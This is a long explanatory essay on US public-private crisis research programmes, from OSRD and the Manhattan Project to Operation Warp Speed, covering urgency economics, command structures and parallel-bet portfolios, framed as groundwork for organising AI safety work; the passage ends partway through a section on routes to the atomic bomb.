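# Public-private crisis programmes from the Manhattan Project to Operation Warp Speed, and whether AI safety could be organized the same way

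## What a hybrid crisis programme is

In a hybrid crisis programme, a central authority sets the goals and pays for urgent technical work, and several independent firms, universities or laboratories (the programme's *performers*) carry it out. The United States used this arrangement during the Second World War to develop radar, the atomic bomb, mass-produced penicillin and synthetic rubber, and again in 2020 and 2021 to produce COVID-19 vaccines through Operation Warp Speed (OWS). Politicians and scholars have proposed these programmes as models for fighting cancer and climate change, and some now propose them for AI safety, the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm.

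### Why urgency changes the value of waste

Most economic thinking about research policy deals with normal times. It usually concludes that markets pay for too little research and that governments should fill the gap, above all in basic science. Crisis research has the narrower aim of ending a particular emergency. The economists Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, describe crisis problems as "urgent, high-stakes, and often unanticipated". They grant that the label is partly a matter of judgement, but they emphasize urgency most, because losses can pile up quickly or run out of control.

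Urgency strengthens the case for funding redundant work. A funder who pays four teams at once to attack the same problem wastes three teams' work if any one of them would have succeeded alone. In normal times it is cheaper to back the most promising team first and pay the next only if it fails, which also lets later teams learn from earlier ones. But funding teams in sequence takes longer. In a simple example from *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, each vaccine candidate takes a year to develop, so developing four in sequence takes four years and developing them in parallel takes one.

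The same reasoning applies to overspending. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, argue that crises often have an "asymmetric loss function", meaning that spending too little does more damage than spending too much. Let *x* be the programme's spending and *H(x)* the harm that society can still expect after that spending. The total loss is then

*L(x) = x + H(x)*.

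The best budget is the one at which a further dollar lowers the expected harm by a dollar. Suppose, for illustration, that a budget of *x* leaves an expected harm of *H(x)* = 400/*x*, with both in billions of dollars. The best budget is then $20 billion, which gives a total loss, budget plus expected harm, of $40 billion. A budget of $10 billion raises the total to $50 billion, while a budget of $30 billion raises it only to about $43 billion. Spending $10 billion too little therefore adds three times as much to the total loss as spending $10 billion too much.

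For the pandemic, D'Souza and colleagues cite a forecast of $16 trillion in total US losses, or $26 billion a day. The OWS budget of about $18 billion was less than one day's losses. This comparison is a little generous to OWS, since $26 billion is an average over the whole pandemic and getting a vaccine one day sooner does not prevent a full day's losses. But even if each day gained prevented only a tenth of that amount, getting the vaccine a week earlier would have roughly covered the budget.

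Delays between stages also do more harm in a crisis. A drug company normally waits for approval before it builds a factory, because a rejected product would make the factory worthless. In a crisis it can make sense to build first and accept that some plants will turn out to be useless, a practice known as at-risk manufacturing. Gross and Sampat add that crisis programmes should plan for production and distribution from the earliest stages of research, because an invention can't end an emergency if nobody can make it in quantity.

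None of this justifies unlimited budgets. Nobody knows the shape of *H(x)* in advance, and D'Souza and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell the right level of very high spending from overspending. The argument also weakens as a problem becomes less pressing. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year, close to the annual toll of COVID-19 during the pandemic, but it does not spread from person to person or close schools, and the science is less settled. D'Souza and colleagues therefore think that slower, step-by-step funding may suit it better.

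### Who sets the goal, who pays and who does the work

People often describe the wartime programmes as "centralized", a word that covers who sets the goal, who pays and who does the work. A programme can centralize some of these and not others.

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) directed civilian war research in the United States but contracted the work out to universities and firms. Its forerunner, the National Defense Research Committee, had decided at its first meeting, on 2 July 1940, to use contracts instead of running its own laboratories. Until then, the federal government had paid for very little outside research, except in agriculture. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes this arrangement, the core of the hybrid design, as "centralized in direction but decentralized in performance".

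Two other designs mark the ends of the scale. Under pure centralization, one public authority sets the goal, pays for the work, and either does it itself or allows only one performer. The National Institute of Health of the 1930s came close, since it spent most of its small budget in its own laboratories. Under pure pluralism, many actors choose their own goals and methods, with no central funder or coordinator. Much COVID-19 research outside the vaccine effort tended toward this design. Gross and Sampat report that researchers around the world turned to the disease on their own initiative and wrote more than 130,000 academic articles on it by April 2021. Researchers also ran many trials on a single drug, hydroxychloroquine, while trials were competing for a limited supply of patients.

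A programme is hybrid because several independent institutions do the work, but it need not spread its money widely among them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the California Institute of Technology, for example, together received about 40 per cent of OSRD's research spending.

### Five programmes

OSRD had the broadest task of the five: to develop weapons, equipment and medical treatments for the war. President Franklin Roosevelt created its forerunner in June 1940 and OSRD itself a year later, and it closed in 1947. It spent over $536 million (more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars) through more than 2,500 contracts. The results included radar systems, some 3,000 patents and the proximity fuze, which detonates a shell when it comes near its target.

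The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946 under the US Army. Its single goal was to build an atomic bomb before Germany could, and the first test succeeded on 16 July 1945. In an earlier draft of the chapter on Operation Warp Speed, D'Souza and Snyder put the project's cost at about $2.2 billion by 1945, or $37 billion in 2023 dollars. This was roughly four times what the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) spent on all its subjects together.

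Howard Florey's laboratory at Oxford had purified penicillin but could not make enough of it for human testing, so in 1941 Florey went to the United States for help. OSRD's Committee on Medical Research encouraged companies to scale up production from mould. It also backed a parallel attempt to synthesize the drug chemically, which failed during the war. Gross and Sampat report that monthly output rose from 40 million units in 1942 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. At about a million units per patient, output grew from enough for 40 patients a month to enough for 650,000. The programme had no single budget. Companies paid for much of the production work themselves, several agencies helped, and OSRD's entire medical branch authorized only about $25 million in contracts for all diseases and injuries.

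The synthetic rubber programme was a response to Japan's conquests in South-East Asia in early 1942, which cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber. The armed forces needed rubber mainly for tyres. The federal government financed new plants, and rubber, oil and chemical companies ran them. By the end of the war synthetic rubber met most of the country's needs.

OWS started on 15 May 2020 as a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services, the Department of Defense and private companies. Its central goal was 300 million doses of a safe and effective COVID-19 vaccine, with the first doses available by January 2021. Most accounts put its cost at $18 billion, or about $21 billion in 2023 dollars, though two officials who worked on it have suggested $26 billion to $30 billion. Vaccination began in December 2020, and four of the six vaccines that OWS backed eventually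 won US approval. Supply lagged, with only 63 million doses delivered by the end of January 2021. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that the vaccines prevented 235,000 US deaths in their first ten months of use, but the programme's own contribution is only the part of that total that came from having the vaccines sooner.

These totals cover different things, so they cannot be used to rank the programmes by value for money. OSRD's figure is mainly for research and development, the Manhattan Project's includes full-scale production plants, and OWS's includes factories and purchases of finished doses.

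The table places the five programmes on the scale, with the two contrasting cases from above.

| Programme | Sets the goal | Pays | Does the work | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD | OSRD, with the armed services | Federal government | Universities and firms | Hybrid |
| Manhattan Project | President and Army | Federal government | University laboratories and industrial contractors | Hybrid, with bomb design at one laboratory |
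| Wartime penicillin | OSRD, later also the War Production Board | Firms and federal agencies | Firms, universities and a federal laboratory | Loose hybrid |
| Synthetic rubber | Federal government | Federal government | Rubber, oil and chemical companies | Hybrid |
| OWS | Federal government | Mainly federal government | Vaccine companies | Hybrid |
| National Institute of Health, 1930s | The institute | Federal government | Mostly its own laboratories | Near pure centralization |
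| COVID-19 research outside the vaccine effort | Mostly the researchers | Many funders | Universities, hospitals and firms | Near pure pluralism |

The penicillin programme fits least well, because the central authority persuaded and coordinated a good deal but paid for little. Pfizer is a smaller exception of the same kind within OWS, because it took a federal purchase contract but no federal money for development.

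A programme can also be more centralized in some parts than in others. OSRD was a hybrid agency, but its radar research was almost purely centralized. It concentrated the research in one laboratory at MIT, which grew to nearly 4,000 people, and rejected a proposal to divide the work among other universities because the parts of a radar system depended so closely on one another. In the search for malaria drugs, chemists could make and test compounds separately, so OSRD's medical committee coordinated work on more than 14,000 of them, with information from over 100 firms and institutions. How easily a problem could be divided seems to have mattered more than any general belief in central control.

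### Why "a new Manhattan Project" misleads

In February 2020, three weeks after the first confirmed US case of COVID-19, the White House adviser Peter Navarro called for a "Manhattan Project" for vaccines. Advocates of the Apollo programme and the War on Cancer had made the same comparison decades earlier. Gross and Sampat think the comparison misrepresents the wartime effort.

The atomic programme began as one of dozens that OSRD ran. A government committee on uranium, dating from 1939, became part of OSRD's forerunner in 1940, and its leaders disagreed at first about whether fission had any military use. OSRD wrote over 100 contracts for fission research, worth $19 million, compared with the $28 million it had spent on radar by April 1943. The Army started building plants in 1942 and took over the research on 1 May 1943, after physicists in Chicago had produced the first controlled chain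 reaction. The Manhattan Project, as most people remember it, was the late and expensive stage of a longer effort. The OSRD research before it cost less than 1 per cent as much.

A government that copies only the late stage often has neither the settled goal nor the workable science that this stage requires. D'Souza and colleagues compare two wartime vaccine efforts. A US commission produced the country's first licensed influenza vaccine in less than two years, building on laboratory work from the 1930s. Crash programmes against anthrax and other germs failed because researchers understood those germs much less well.

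The comparison also leaves out how many problems a crisis can bring at once. OSRD worked on weapons, detection, communications and medicine together, and looked for gaps between them. The official aims of OWS included treatments and tests as well as vaccines, according to American Affairs' *Inside Operation Warp Speed*, but most of the money went to vaccines. In an essay on the wartime model, Gross and Sampat list areas they think lacked comparable direction, including contact tracing, patient care, and safety in schools and workplaces.

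The Manhattan comparison still has some merit. Operation Warp Speed deliberately copied the bomb project by backing several technologies at once and building factories before it had results, and it got its vaccines. Those practices suited a problem that required one product for one large buyer. Gross and Sampat's case for a broader agency in 2020 is harder to test because nobody tried one. They also warn that much of the evidence on the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) comes from the people who ran it, some of whom had their own views on science policy to promote. OSRD seems the better model for a crisis that raises many different problems, and the Manhattan Project for a crisis that raises a single problem and where the underlying science is ready.

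How useful this history is now depends on whether the hybrid design itself made these programmes fast, or whether their speed came mostly from fear, money and earlier science. It also depends on whether AI safety contains problems that a central funder can define, assign to independent groups and recognize as solved.

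## Who sets the goals and gives the orders

### The founding of OSRD

The American wartime research programme began with a few scientists who had no official authority to start one. In June 1940, as France was falling to Germany, they feared that the United States would soon have to fight without modern weapons. Their leader was Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organization. His allies were Karl Compton, president of MIT; James Conant, president of Harvard; and Frank Jewett, who headed both the National Academy of Sciences and Bell Laboratories. In mid-June Bush took President Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a committee of civilian scientists to develop military technology. Roosevelt agreed, and on 27 June he formally created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), with Bush as chairman.

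The committee had eight members, who at first were also its entire staff. They were the four men behind the proposal, the physicist Richard Tolman, the patent commissioner Conway Coe, and one representative each from the Army and the Navy. Roosevelt paid for the committee from his discretionary funds, so it did not have to wait for Congress to approve a budget. Critics complained that the committee was a way for a small group of scientists to go around the established channels and get money and authority. Gross and Sampat quote Bush, who later admitted that this was "exactly what it was". He added that no other method would have launched a broad programme quickly enough.

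Roosevelt had allowed the committee either to do research itself or to pay others to do it, and it chose to pay others through contracts. Earlier plans for large-scale federal support of science had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers needed some control over how their money was spent. Contracts avoided this dispute by letting the committee choose the problem while most researchers stayed at their own universities and companies. In the summer of 1940 the committee surveyed universities to learn what laboratories and staff they had, and within a year it had placed more than 200 contracts.

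The committee's remit soon proved too narrow because it left development to the armed services, excluded medicine and gave the committee no good way to coordinate with military laboratories. On 28 June 1941 Roosevelt issued Executive Order 8807, which placed the NDRC inside a new agency, OSRD. Bush became OSRD's director, and Congress now provided the money. Conant took over the NDRC, and A. N. Richards, a pharmacologist at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired a new Committee on Medical Research. The order required OSRD to advise the president on defence research, mobilize the country's scientists, draw up broad research plans and supplement the work of other agencies.

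Bush was reluctant to take on medicine, where several groups were already competing to run wartime research. According to Gross and Sampat, he agreed only after he was assured that Roosevelt would back him in any conflict with other agencies. Bush had direct access to the president throughout the war but used it sparingly.

### How OSRD turned a need into a contract

An idea for a weapons project could come from OSRD's own scientists, the armed services or an Allied government. It went first to a section, a small group of specialists in one military problem. The section drew up a plan that included the expected cost, the duration and a list of possible contractors. The NDRC voted on these proposals at weekly meetings and forwarded them to Bush, who made the final decision. He could approve urgent requests on the spot. A review could take as little as a week, and contractors usually started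 work once they had a letter of intent, well before they signed a contract.

Bush's first condition for any project was that it would help win the war. He put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rocketry, for example, because he thought the bomb was more likely to be ready in time. OSRD did develop simpler rockets, and the division that worked on them became its second largest.

Scientists were scarcer than money. By October 1941, OSRD's research already involved 78 per cent of the country's leading physicists and 52 per cent of its leading chemists. OSRD therefore ranked its projects to decide which should get the best people and the scarcest materials, with radar, fission and penicillin near the top. It also had an office that handled draft deferments for its contractors' technical staff, so contractors often depended on OSRD to keep their staff, even if they might not have to obey it as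 a soldier obeys an officer.

Medical projects, by contrast, usually began with proposals from laboratories. More than thirty expert committees of the National Research Council, an independent scientific body, reviewed the proposals and gave each one a letter grade. The Committee on Medical Research usually followed the reviewers' advice, and Bush gave the final approval. If nobody proposed work on a problem that the committee considered important, its members approached suitable researchers themselves.

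The divisions stood between Bush and the performers, each with its own chief and sections. The NDRC started with five divisions and reorganized into eighteen in December 1942, along with several panels and special sections. They differed enormously in size. From 1943 on, the radar division authorized about $105 million in contracts, while a committee on tropical damage to equipment authorized about $230,000. The divisions ran their own programmes fairly independently. Sometimes they fought over work that crossed their boundaries, such as using radar to aim guns. In one such case the two sides set up a joint venture, and in another Bush imposed a decision.

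The centre decided which problems mattered, who would work on them and when to stop, but left the method largely to the contractors. A typical contract described the problem in general terms and set a date for a final report, and OSRD renewed it if the work was going well. Gross and Sampat call this "top-down priority setting". The label fits in that Bush could refuse a project, but it is a little misleading about where ideas came from. Bush recalled that most of the worthwhile programmes "originated at grass roots", in sections where specialists met officers who knew the problem from the field.

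### What OSRD could not order

OSRD could develop a weapon, but the Army or Navy had to buy and use it. In his original proposal, Bush promised to "aid and supplement, and not replace" the work of the two military departments, and he repeated this when he first met their secretaries. The Naval Research Laboratory still saw the new committee as a competitor. Bush had no power to command a Navy laboratory, so he won support from other Navy offices and eventually got his way.

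Most contact between OSRD and the military took place at a lower level. Each division had military liaison officers, who passed information between the laboratory and the services, helped arrange field tests and prepared for large-scale purchases. These officers changed often and took their knowledge with them, so OSRD kept contacts at several ranks. Bush also chaired a committee that advised the military chiefs on new weapons, which brought scientists closer to decisions about strategy.

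OSRD also found that it had to stay involved after delivering a device, because military testers sometimes misused new equipment or drew the wrong conclusions from testing it. It began sending scientists into the field to run tests, train operators, and make sure that commanders did not give up on a device after early faults or use it for jobs it could not do.

The search for malaria drugs shows how much depended on the user. After the Japanese seized Java in 1942 and cut off most of the supply of quinine, researchers studied a substitute called atabrine. Soldiers disliked its side effects, which included stomach trouble and discoloured skin, and generals hesitated to make them take it. In 1943 OSRD established that the drug was safe and effective, but it came into wide use only after what amounted to an order from General Douglas MacArthur. Malaria cases had fallen sharply by 1944.

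### The Army takes command of the bomb

Fission research started under OSRD's ordinary procedures and soon outgrew them. When the NDRC's leaders disagreed about its military value, they asked physicists who were not closely involved in the research to judge it. The physicists recommended a much stronger effort, though they warned that useful results would probably take years. Spending then tripled, but only to a few hundred thousand dollars.

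By the autumn of 1941 Bush had decided that the president should make any commitment to build a bomb. In October he told Roosevelt that the case for a bomb rested only on laboratory experiments and that nobody knew whether separating uranium at full scale would work. Roosevelt told him to proceed. In 1942 the scientists in charge of the research proposed pilot plants for five production methods at once, before any of the methods had been shown to work. Bush and Conant sent the proposal to the president, the vice-president and the secretary of war, and suggested that the Army handle the construction.

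The Army gave the job to its Corps of Engineers and in September 1942 put Leslie Groves, an officer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, in charge. Groves had much more direct control than Bush had over an ordinary OSRD contract. He could acquire sites, bring in companies, and set deadlines and security rules for the whole project. A small Military Policy Committee above him settled the main policy questions. Bush chaired it, with Conant as his alternate, and the other members were a senior Army officer and a senior Navy officer. Groves therefore had to satisfy one small group on policy instead of many departments.

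Groves also needed materials that other war programmes wanted. The War Production Board, which controlled wartime industry, rated orders by priority, and factories had to fill higher-rated orders first. Within days of his appointment, Groves persuaded the board's head, Donald Nelson, to let him give critical orders the top rating, AAA, though most of the project's orders carried a lower one at first.

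OSRD kept the research until 1 May 1943, when its fission contracts and several of its staff moved to the Army. Gross and Sampat cite the historian Richard Hewlett, who wrote that Groves immediately turned the research groups into "an engineering and production effort". The Army now decided where to build, which methods to keep and how fast to go. University scientists kept working out the physics, and industrial contractors ran the production sites. Bush, Conant and Tolman stayed on as advisers.

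By the time Groves took over the research, the main problem was making enough uranium or plutonium. A commander with his powers could have done little to settle the earlier scientific questions by giving orders.

### Two departments run Operation Warp Speed

Two cabinet members, Health and Human Services (HHS) Secretary Alex Azar and Defense Secretary Mark Esper, jointly chaired OWS, which had no single director like Bush or Groves. Only one level therefore separated the programme's day-to-day leaders from President Donald Trump. The programme's legal basis was a June 2020 memorandum between the two departments, according to *COVID-19* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

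Those leaders were Moncef Slaoui, who had run vaccine development at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, and General Gustave Perna, who headed the Army's supply organization. Fortune (2020) reported that Slaoui would work as a volunteer. As chief adviser, he gave technical advice on developing and making vaccines. Perna, the chief operating officer, coordinated supplies, production and delivery. The split matched the departments' strengths, since HHS had the scientists and Defense had the planners, logistics staff and contract managers. Officials from both told GAO the vaccine effort had needed both kinds of expertise.

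HHS also gave leading roles to two senior officials of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a vaccine or drug may be sold. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS announces leadership team for Operation Warp Speed* listed Peter Marks as head of vaccines and Janet Woodcock as head of treatments at the launch. Their appointment gave OWS people who knew what a regulator would need to see, but it also meant that FDA officials were helping to lead a programme whose products their agency would judge.

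Each of the six vaccine companies had a project coordination team of federal staff and contractors. In autumn 2020 these teams met with their companies every day to look for scientific and technical risks and find out what the companies needed. Other federal staff worked inside the factories and reported supply problems to the leadership daily. When two factories could not hire quality-control staff fast enough, OWS asked the Defense Department to lend them 16 people.

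In Operation Warp Speed, an HHS official led each coordination team, but a director appointed by the Defense Department oversaw all the teams. Representatives of two of six companies told GAO that they had to report the same information several times to different agencies, or to different groups within one agency. They found this distracting and were sometimes unsure who in the government was making the decisions, though they said coordination improved over time. Their complaints suggest a drawback of joint command that OSRD, with a single director, had largely avoided, but they don't prove that it caused a serious delay.

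Army contracting staff helped the programme move quickly. Army officials negotiated agreements with five of the six companies, using a flexible type of contract that the Defense Department had authority to use. The staff had regular access to senior leaders, who were ready to review documents as soon as they arrived. Officials told GAO that this cut months from the usual process. The Army's specialist office for biological defence had only 10 to 12 employees working directly with the coordination teams, and it asked them to work longer hours. It got permission to add about 75 more only around May 2021, after the first three vaccines were in use.

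OWS also had a modern version of Groves's priority rating. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can require a supplier to fill certain orders before others. By December 2020 officials had given priority ratings to 18 supply contracts for the vaccine companies, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). One company used its priority to get fats, bags and filters for vaccine production. But a rating moves an order forward without creating new supply, and the programme's staff handbook warned that the act was "not a miracle solution". For instance, the limited capacity for filling vials also had to serve other life-saving medicines.

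In Operation Warp Speed, the federal government chose which vaccines to support, set the target for doses, bought the vaccines and helped resolve shortages. The companies designed and made the vaccines, and ran the trials with federal help.

OWS also had a master schedule meant to align hundreds of tasks across the programme. GAO examined a version from May 2021 and found that it often failed to show how a delay in one task would affect the next. GAO also could not identify a valid critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the earliest possible finish. The first vaccines had reached the public months before that version. Officials and companies may therefore have coordinated more through daily contact than through the central plan, although earlier versions of the schedule might have been better.

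The joint command changed after the first vaccines arrived. In April 2021 the Defense Department and HHS renamed their partnership, and the HHS secretary became responsible for its overall direction, according to GAO's *The Players*. The Defense Department still led most of the practical work on vaccines until HHS took over at the end of the year.

### How broad and how tight the centre should be

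Whether the COVID-19 response needed a central body with a wider remit than Operation Warp Speed depends on who can better set priorities in a crisis. A central body can compare needs, notice gaps and stop needless duplication. But researchers and companies usually know more about what is technically possible and what they could do next.

Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, think the COVID-19 response might have gained from a broader effort like OSRD's, which they describe as "many moonshots pursued all at once". The existing agencies found it hard to fill this role. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, relies heavily on scientists to propose their own topics and review each other's proposals. In ordinary times this protects scientific freedom and draws on a wide range of ideas. In 2020, Gross and Sampat argue, this system and the paperwork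 that has built up around grants made the agency slower to turn to new problems. OSRD was new, had clear lines of command and could invent its procedures as it went along.

Gross and Sampat also give reasons for caution, the most important being how much the research system had grown. OSRD could choose from hundreds of firms and dozens of universities. By 2020 the United States had thousands of research firms and nearly 300 active research universities, and there were many more abroad. Gross and Sampat put OSRD's highest annual budget at about $2.5 billion in 2020 dollars, compared with more than $130 billion for all federal research and development in 2019. That is about fifty times as much, while the economy had grown roughly tenfold. In 1940, a small committee that knew most of the leading physicists could plausibly decide who should work on radar. By 2020 there were too many research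 groups for any committee to know them that well, and many were able to start work on COVID-19 without being told. Gross and Sampat accept that the response may simply have been decentralized because the ability to do the research was spread across many organizations.

In the 1940s, Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia argued that OSRD's leaders relied too heavily on elite institutions and people they already knew, which would keep useful ideas from reaching them and delay solutions. He wanted politicians and ordinary citizens to have a say in the research agenda, while Bush wanted scientists to guide it. The research system has grown since then, which makes Kilgore's worry about missed ideas more serious.

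Dispersed ability is a good reason to let performers choose their methods and propose projects, but a weaker reason to have nobody keep track of all the work. When thousands of groups can start work on their own, more of them are likely to repeat one another's work, as the many overlapping trials of hydroxychloroquine suggest. OSRD's malaria programme had a looser central body that might suit such conditions. Its coordinating board, which included the armed services as well as civilian researchers, set priorities, and a survey office gathered and circulated results on new compounds. Many participating firms never signed a formal contract. A board like this can tell everyone which questions nobody is working on, though it cannot order a firm to change course.

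Coordination also takes time. Gross and Sampat warn that it can do harm when managers are already overstretched, and the repeated reporting under Operation Warp Speed was a mild example. For future crises, they suggest either giving existing agencies emergency contract powers or creating a separate agency that would stay dormant until a crisis began. Emergency powers would keep the expertise that agencies already have, but might leave gaps between them. A dormant agency could handle the whole problem if it kept enough trained staff to start quickly.

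Either arrangement would also need a source of good priorities. OSRD got its priorities from the armed services, whose officers could report what was failing in the field and later use whatever solved it. During the pandemic, the needs were spread among hospitals, schools, employers and households, and no one could speak for them as a general could for the military. A broader agency in 2020 would have had to build connections with these groups first, or it might have directed a lot of research at the wrong problems.

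## Parallel bets and how many to place

Once a programme has a goal, its leaders have to decide how many ways of reaching it to fund at once. With only one, a single bad idea can make the whole effort fail, but with too many, they spend money, staff and materials on attempts that barely improve the odds. Economists have a simple rule for choosing the number, and in a large crisis it is usually higher than governments have been willing to fund.

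### What one more bet is worth

Suppose that bet *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of success and that the bets are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another any more likely. The chance that they all fail is then the product of their separate chances of failing, so the chance of at least one success is

*P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)*,

where ∏ stands for multiplying together the terms for all the bets. Five bets with a 20 per cent chance each give a 67 per cent chance of at least one success, and ten give 89 per cent.

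If one success solves the problem, another bet helps only when all the others fail. Suppose *n* bets are already in place and each has the same probability *p*. The next bet makes a difference if those *n* fail, which has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and it then succeeds, which has probability *p*. If success is worth *V* and the bet costs *c*, the next bet is worth placing as long as

*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ × *V* > *c*.

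The economist Frederic Scherer used the same rule, in different notation, in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966). If each bet costs $1 billion and has a 20 per cent chance of success, and success is worth $1,000 billion, the first bet is worth $200 billion. The tenth is worth about $27 billion, because it matters only if the other nine fail. The 24th is worth $1.18 billion, slightly more than its cost, and the 25th only $0.94 billion, so the programme should place 24 bets.

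The table shows how this number changes with the assumptions.

| Chance of success per bet | Value of success | Cost per bet | Bets worth placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1,000 billion | $1 billion | 24 |
| 20% | $10,000 billion | $1 billion | 35 |
| 20% | $1,000 billion | $10 billion | 14 |
| 50% | $1,000 billion | $1 billion | 9 |
| 10% | $1,000 billion | $1 billion | 44 |

Making success ten times as valuable adds only 11 bets, which is reassuring because nobody can put an exact value on ending a war or a pandemic. When each bet is less likely to succeed, it makes sense to place more of them, up to a point. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance, even the first would only break even on average. The last few bets add much less than the early ones. In the original example, a programme that stopped at 12 would keep about 95 per cent of the net benefit, but one that stopped at six would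 lose a quarter of it.

The rule covers how many bets to place but not when to place them. Scherer compares running ten approaches at once with running them one after another, when each has a 20 per cent chance of working. Either way, the chance of eventual success is 89 per cent. Running them all at once means paying for ten, while running them in sequence means paying for about four and a half on average but may take ten times as long. A programme can also start with a few approaches and add more in each later period if none has worked. Scherer found that this saves money compared with spreading the same number of bets evenly over the same period, though often only a few per cent.

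### Learning early and dropping losers

In these examples, nobody learns whether a bet was good until it has run to the end. In real projects, people usually get some warning before then. Richard Nelson, an economist who had worked at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, accounted for this in his 1961 paper on parallel research. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), an earlier RAND memorandum, had already outlined the idea. It recommended running projects in parallel during the early, cheaper stages of development, especially when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the total cost.

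*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through Nelson's main example, the development of a fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40 per cent chance that the tests reveal a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor, and it still works in the end but needs another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds several prototypes, it finishes only one, choosing a good design if the tests have revealed any.

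| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two in parallel | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three in parallel | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three in sequence | $80 million | 66 months |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one. The second costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40 to 64 per cent, which saves an average of $12 million in the expensive final stage. A third prototype adds slightly to the cost but saves about four months. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three is the best number.

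Scherer points out that Nelson left out the last plan in the table, in which the Air Force builds one prototype, abandons it if it turns out badly, and then tries another. This plan is the cheapest and the slowest. On Nelson's numbers, it beats building two prototypes in parallel only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Nelson's result that parallel work can save both time and money is therefore less general than it first appears, but his case for parallel work is still strong when delay is expensive.

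Nelson extends the simple rule by noting that a funder can place many small bets first and save the large ones for the approaches that survive early tests. This works best if those tests are cheap and reliable. At-risk manufacturing loses part of this advantage because it commits large sums before the tests are finished.

### When bets fail together

The simple rule also overstates the value of making many similar bets. Approaches to the same problem often share a technology or an assumption, and if the technology doesn't work or the assumption is wrong, they all fail together. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) modelled such correlated failures for COVID-19 vaccines. Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022) explain the model in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*.

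A vaccine in the model can fail at any of four levels:

- There is a 10 per cent chance that no vaccine works against the disease.
- Each platform, or general vaccine technology, has a 20 per cent chance of failing. The economists raised this to 40 per cent for messenger RNA (mRNA) and 60 per cent for DNA, because both were untried.
- Each variety within a platform has another 20 per cent chance of failing.
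- An individual vaccine can fail for reasons of its own. The chance is 50 per cent if it has reached phase 3, the large final trials, and 86 per cent if it has not yet reached human trials.

A phase 3 vaccine on an established platform therefore has a 28.8 per cent chance of success (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5), compared with 21.6 per cent for an mRNA vaccine at the same stage.

D'Souza and colleagues use these figures to choose four vaccines from those in development in 2020. The four with the best individual odds each had a 28.8 per cent chance of success. If their outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 74 per cent. But three of the four used inactivated (killed) virus, an older method, and all three would fail if that method did not work for COVID-19. This shared risk lowers the chance of at least one success to 63 per cent.

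Replacing one of the three with the best mRNA vaccine raises the chance of success to 66 per cent. The mRNA vaccine is less likely to succeed on its own, but it may work if inactivated-virus vaccines fail. The gain of about three percentage points is worth billions of dollars when success is worth trillions.

The effect is larger for larger portfolios. Athey and colleagues list the 20 vaccines that a careful funder would choose first, which together have an 87 per cent chance of producing at least one success. If the same 20 were independent, the figure would be about 98 per cent, so the chance of complete failure is more than six times as high as the simple formula gives. Most of this risk comes from the 10 per cent chance that no vaccine works. Adding more vaccines cannot reduce that part of the risk, so a funder would need a different kind of bet, such as a drug or a better way of limiting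 infection.

The case for adding a bet depends on how much it raises the chance of at least one success, which *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ no longer measures correctly when bets are correlated. In the economists' list, the first mRNA vaccine comes third and adds ten percentage points. The third inactivated-virus vaccine is more likely to succeed than the mRNA vaccine, but it comes ninth and adds less than two percentage points.

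All these probabilities are estimates from published research and conversations with experts. Athey and colleagues warn that different estimates would lead to different portfolios, and that better estimates might be worth as much as a better method of choosing a portfolio. Whatever the exact numbers, a funder needs to know what its projects have in common as well as how promising each one is.

### The routes to the atomic bomb

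The leaders of the Manhattan Project knew far less about the odds when they placed their bets. A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two are almost identical chemically, so engineers had to separate them by mass, which differs by just over 1 per cent. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but uranium-238 turns into it after absorbing neutrons in a reactor. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can then separate it from the uranium.

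Scherer reports that in May 1942 the project's scientists expected each of their five proposed methods to cost about $100 million. Electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion and centrifuges would enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235. The other two methods would make plutonium in reactors that used either graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons.

The experts' ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 they thought gaseous diffusion and centrifuges were the best prospects. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the outer wall. Engineers could not get the machines to work well enough, and in November 1942 the project cancelled its planned centrifuge plant. The idea was sound, and Scherer notes that centrifuges later became the preferred method of poorer countries. A funder that had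 backed only one of the 1941 favourites might have chosen a technology that would not be ready in time for the war.

Four routes reached production, including one that was not among the original five.

| Route | How it worked | Plant | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
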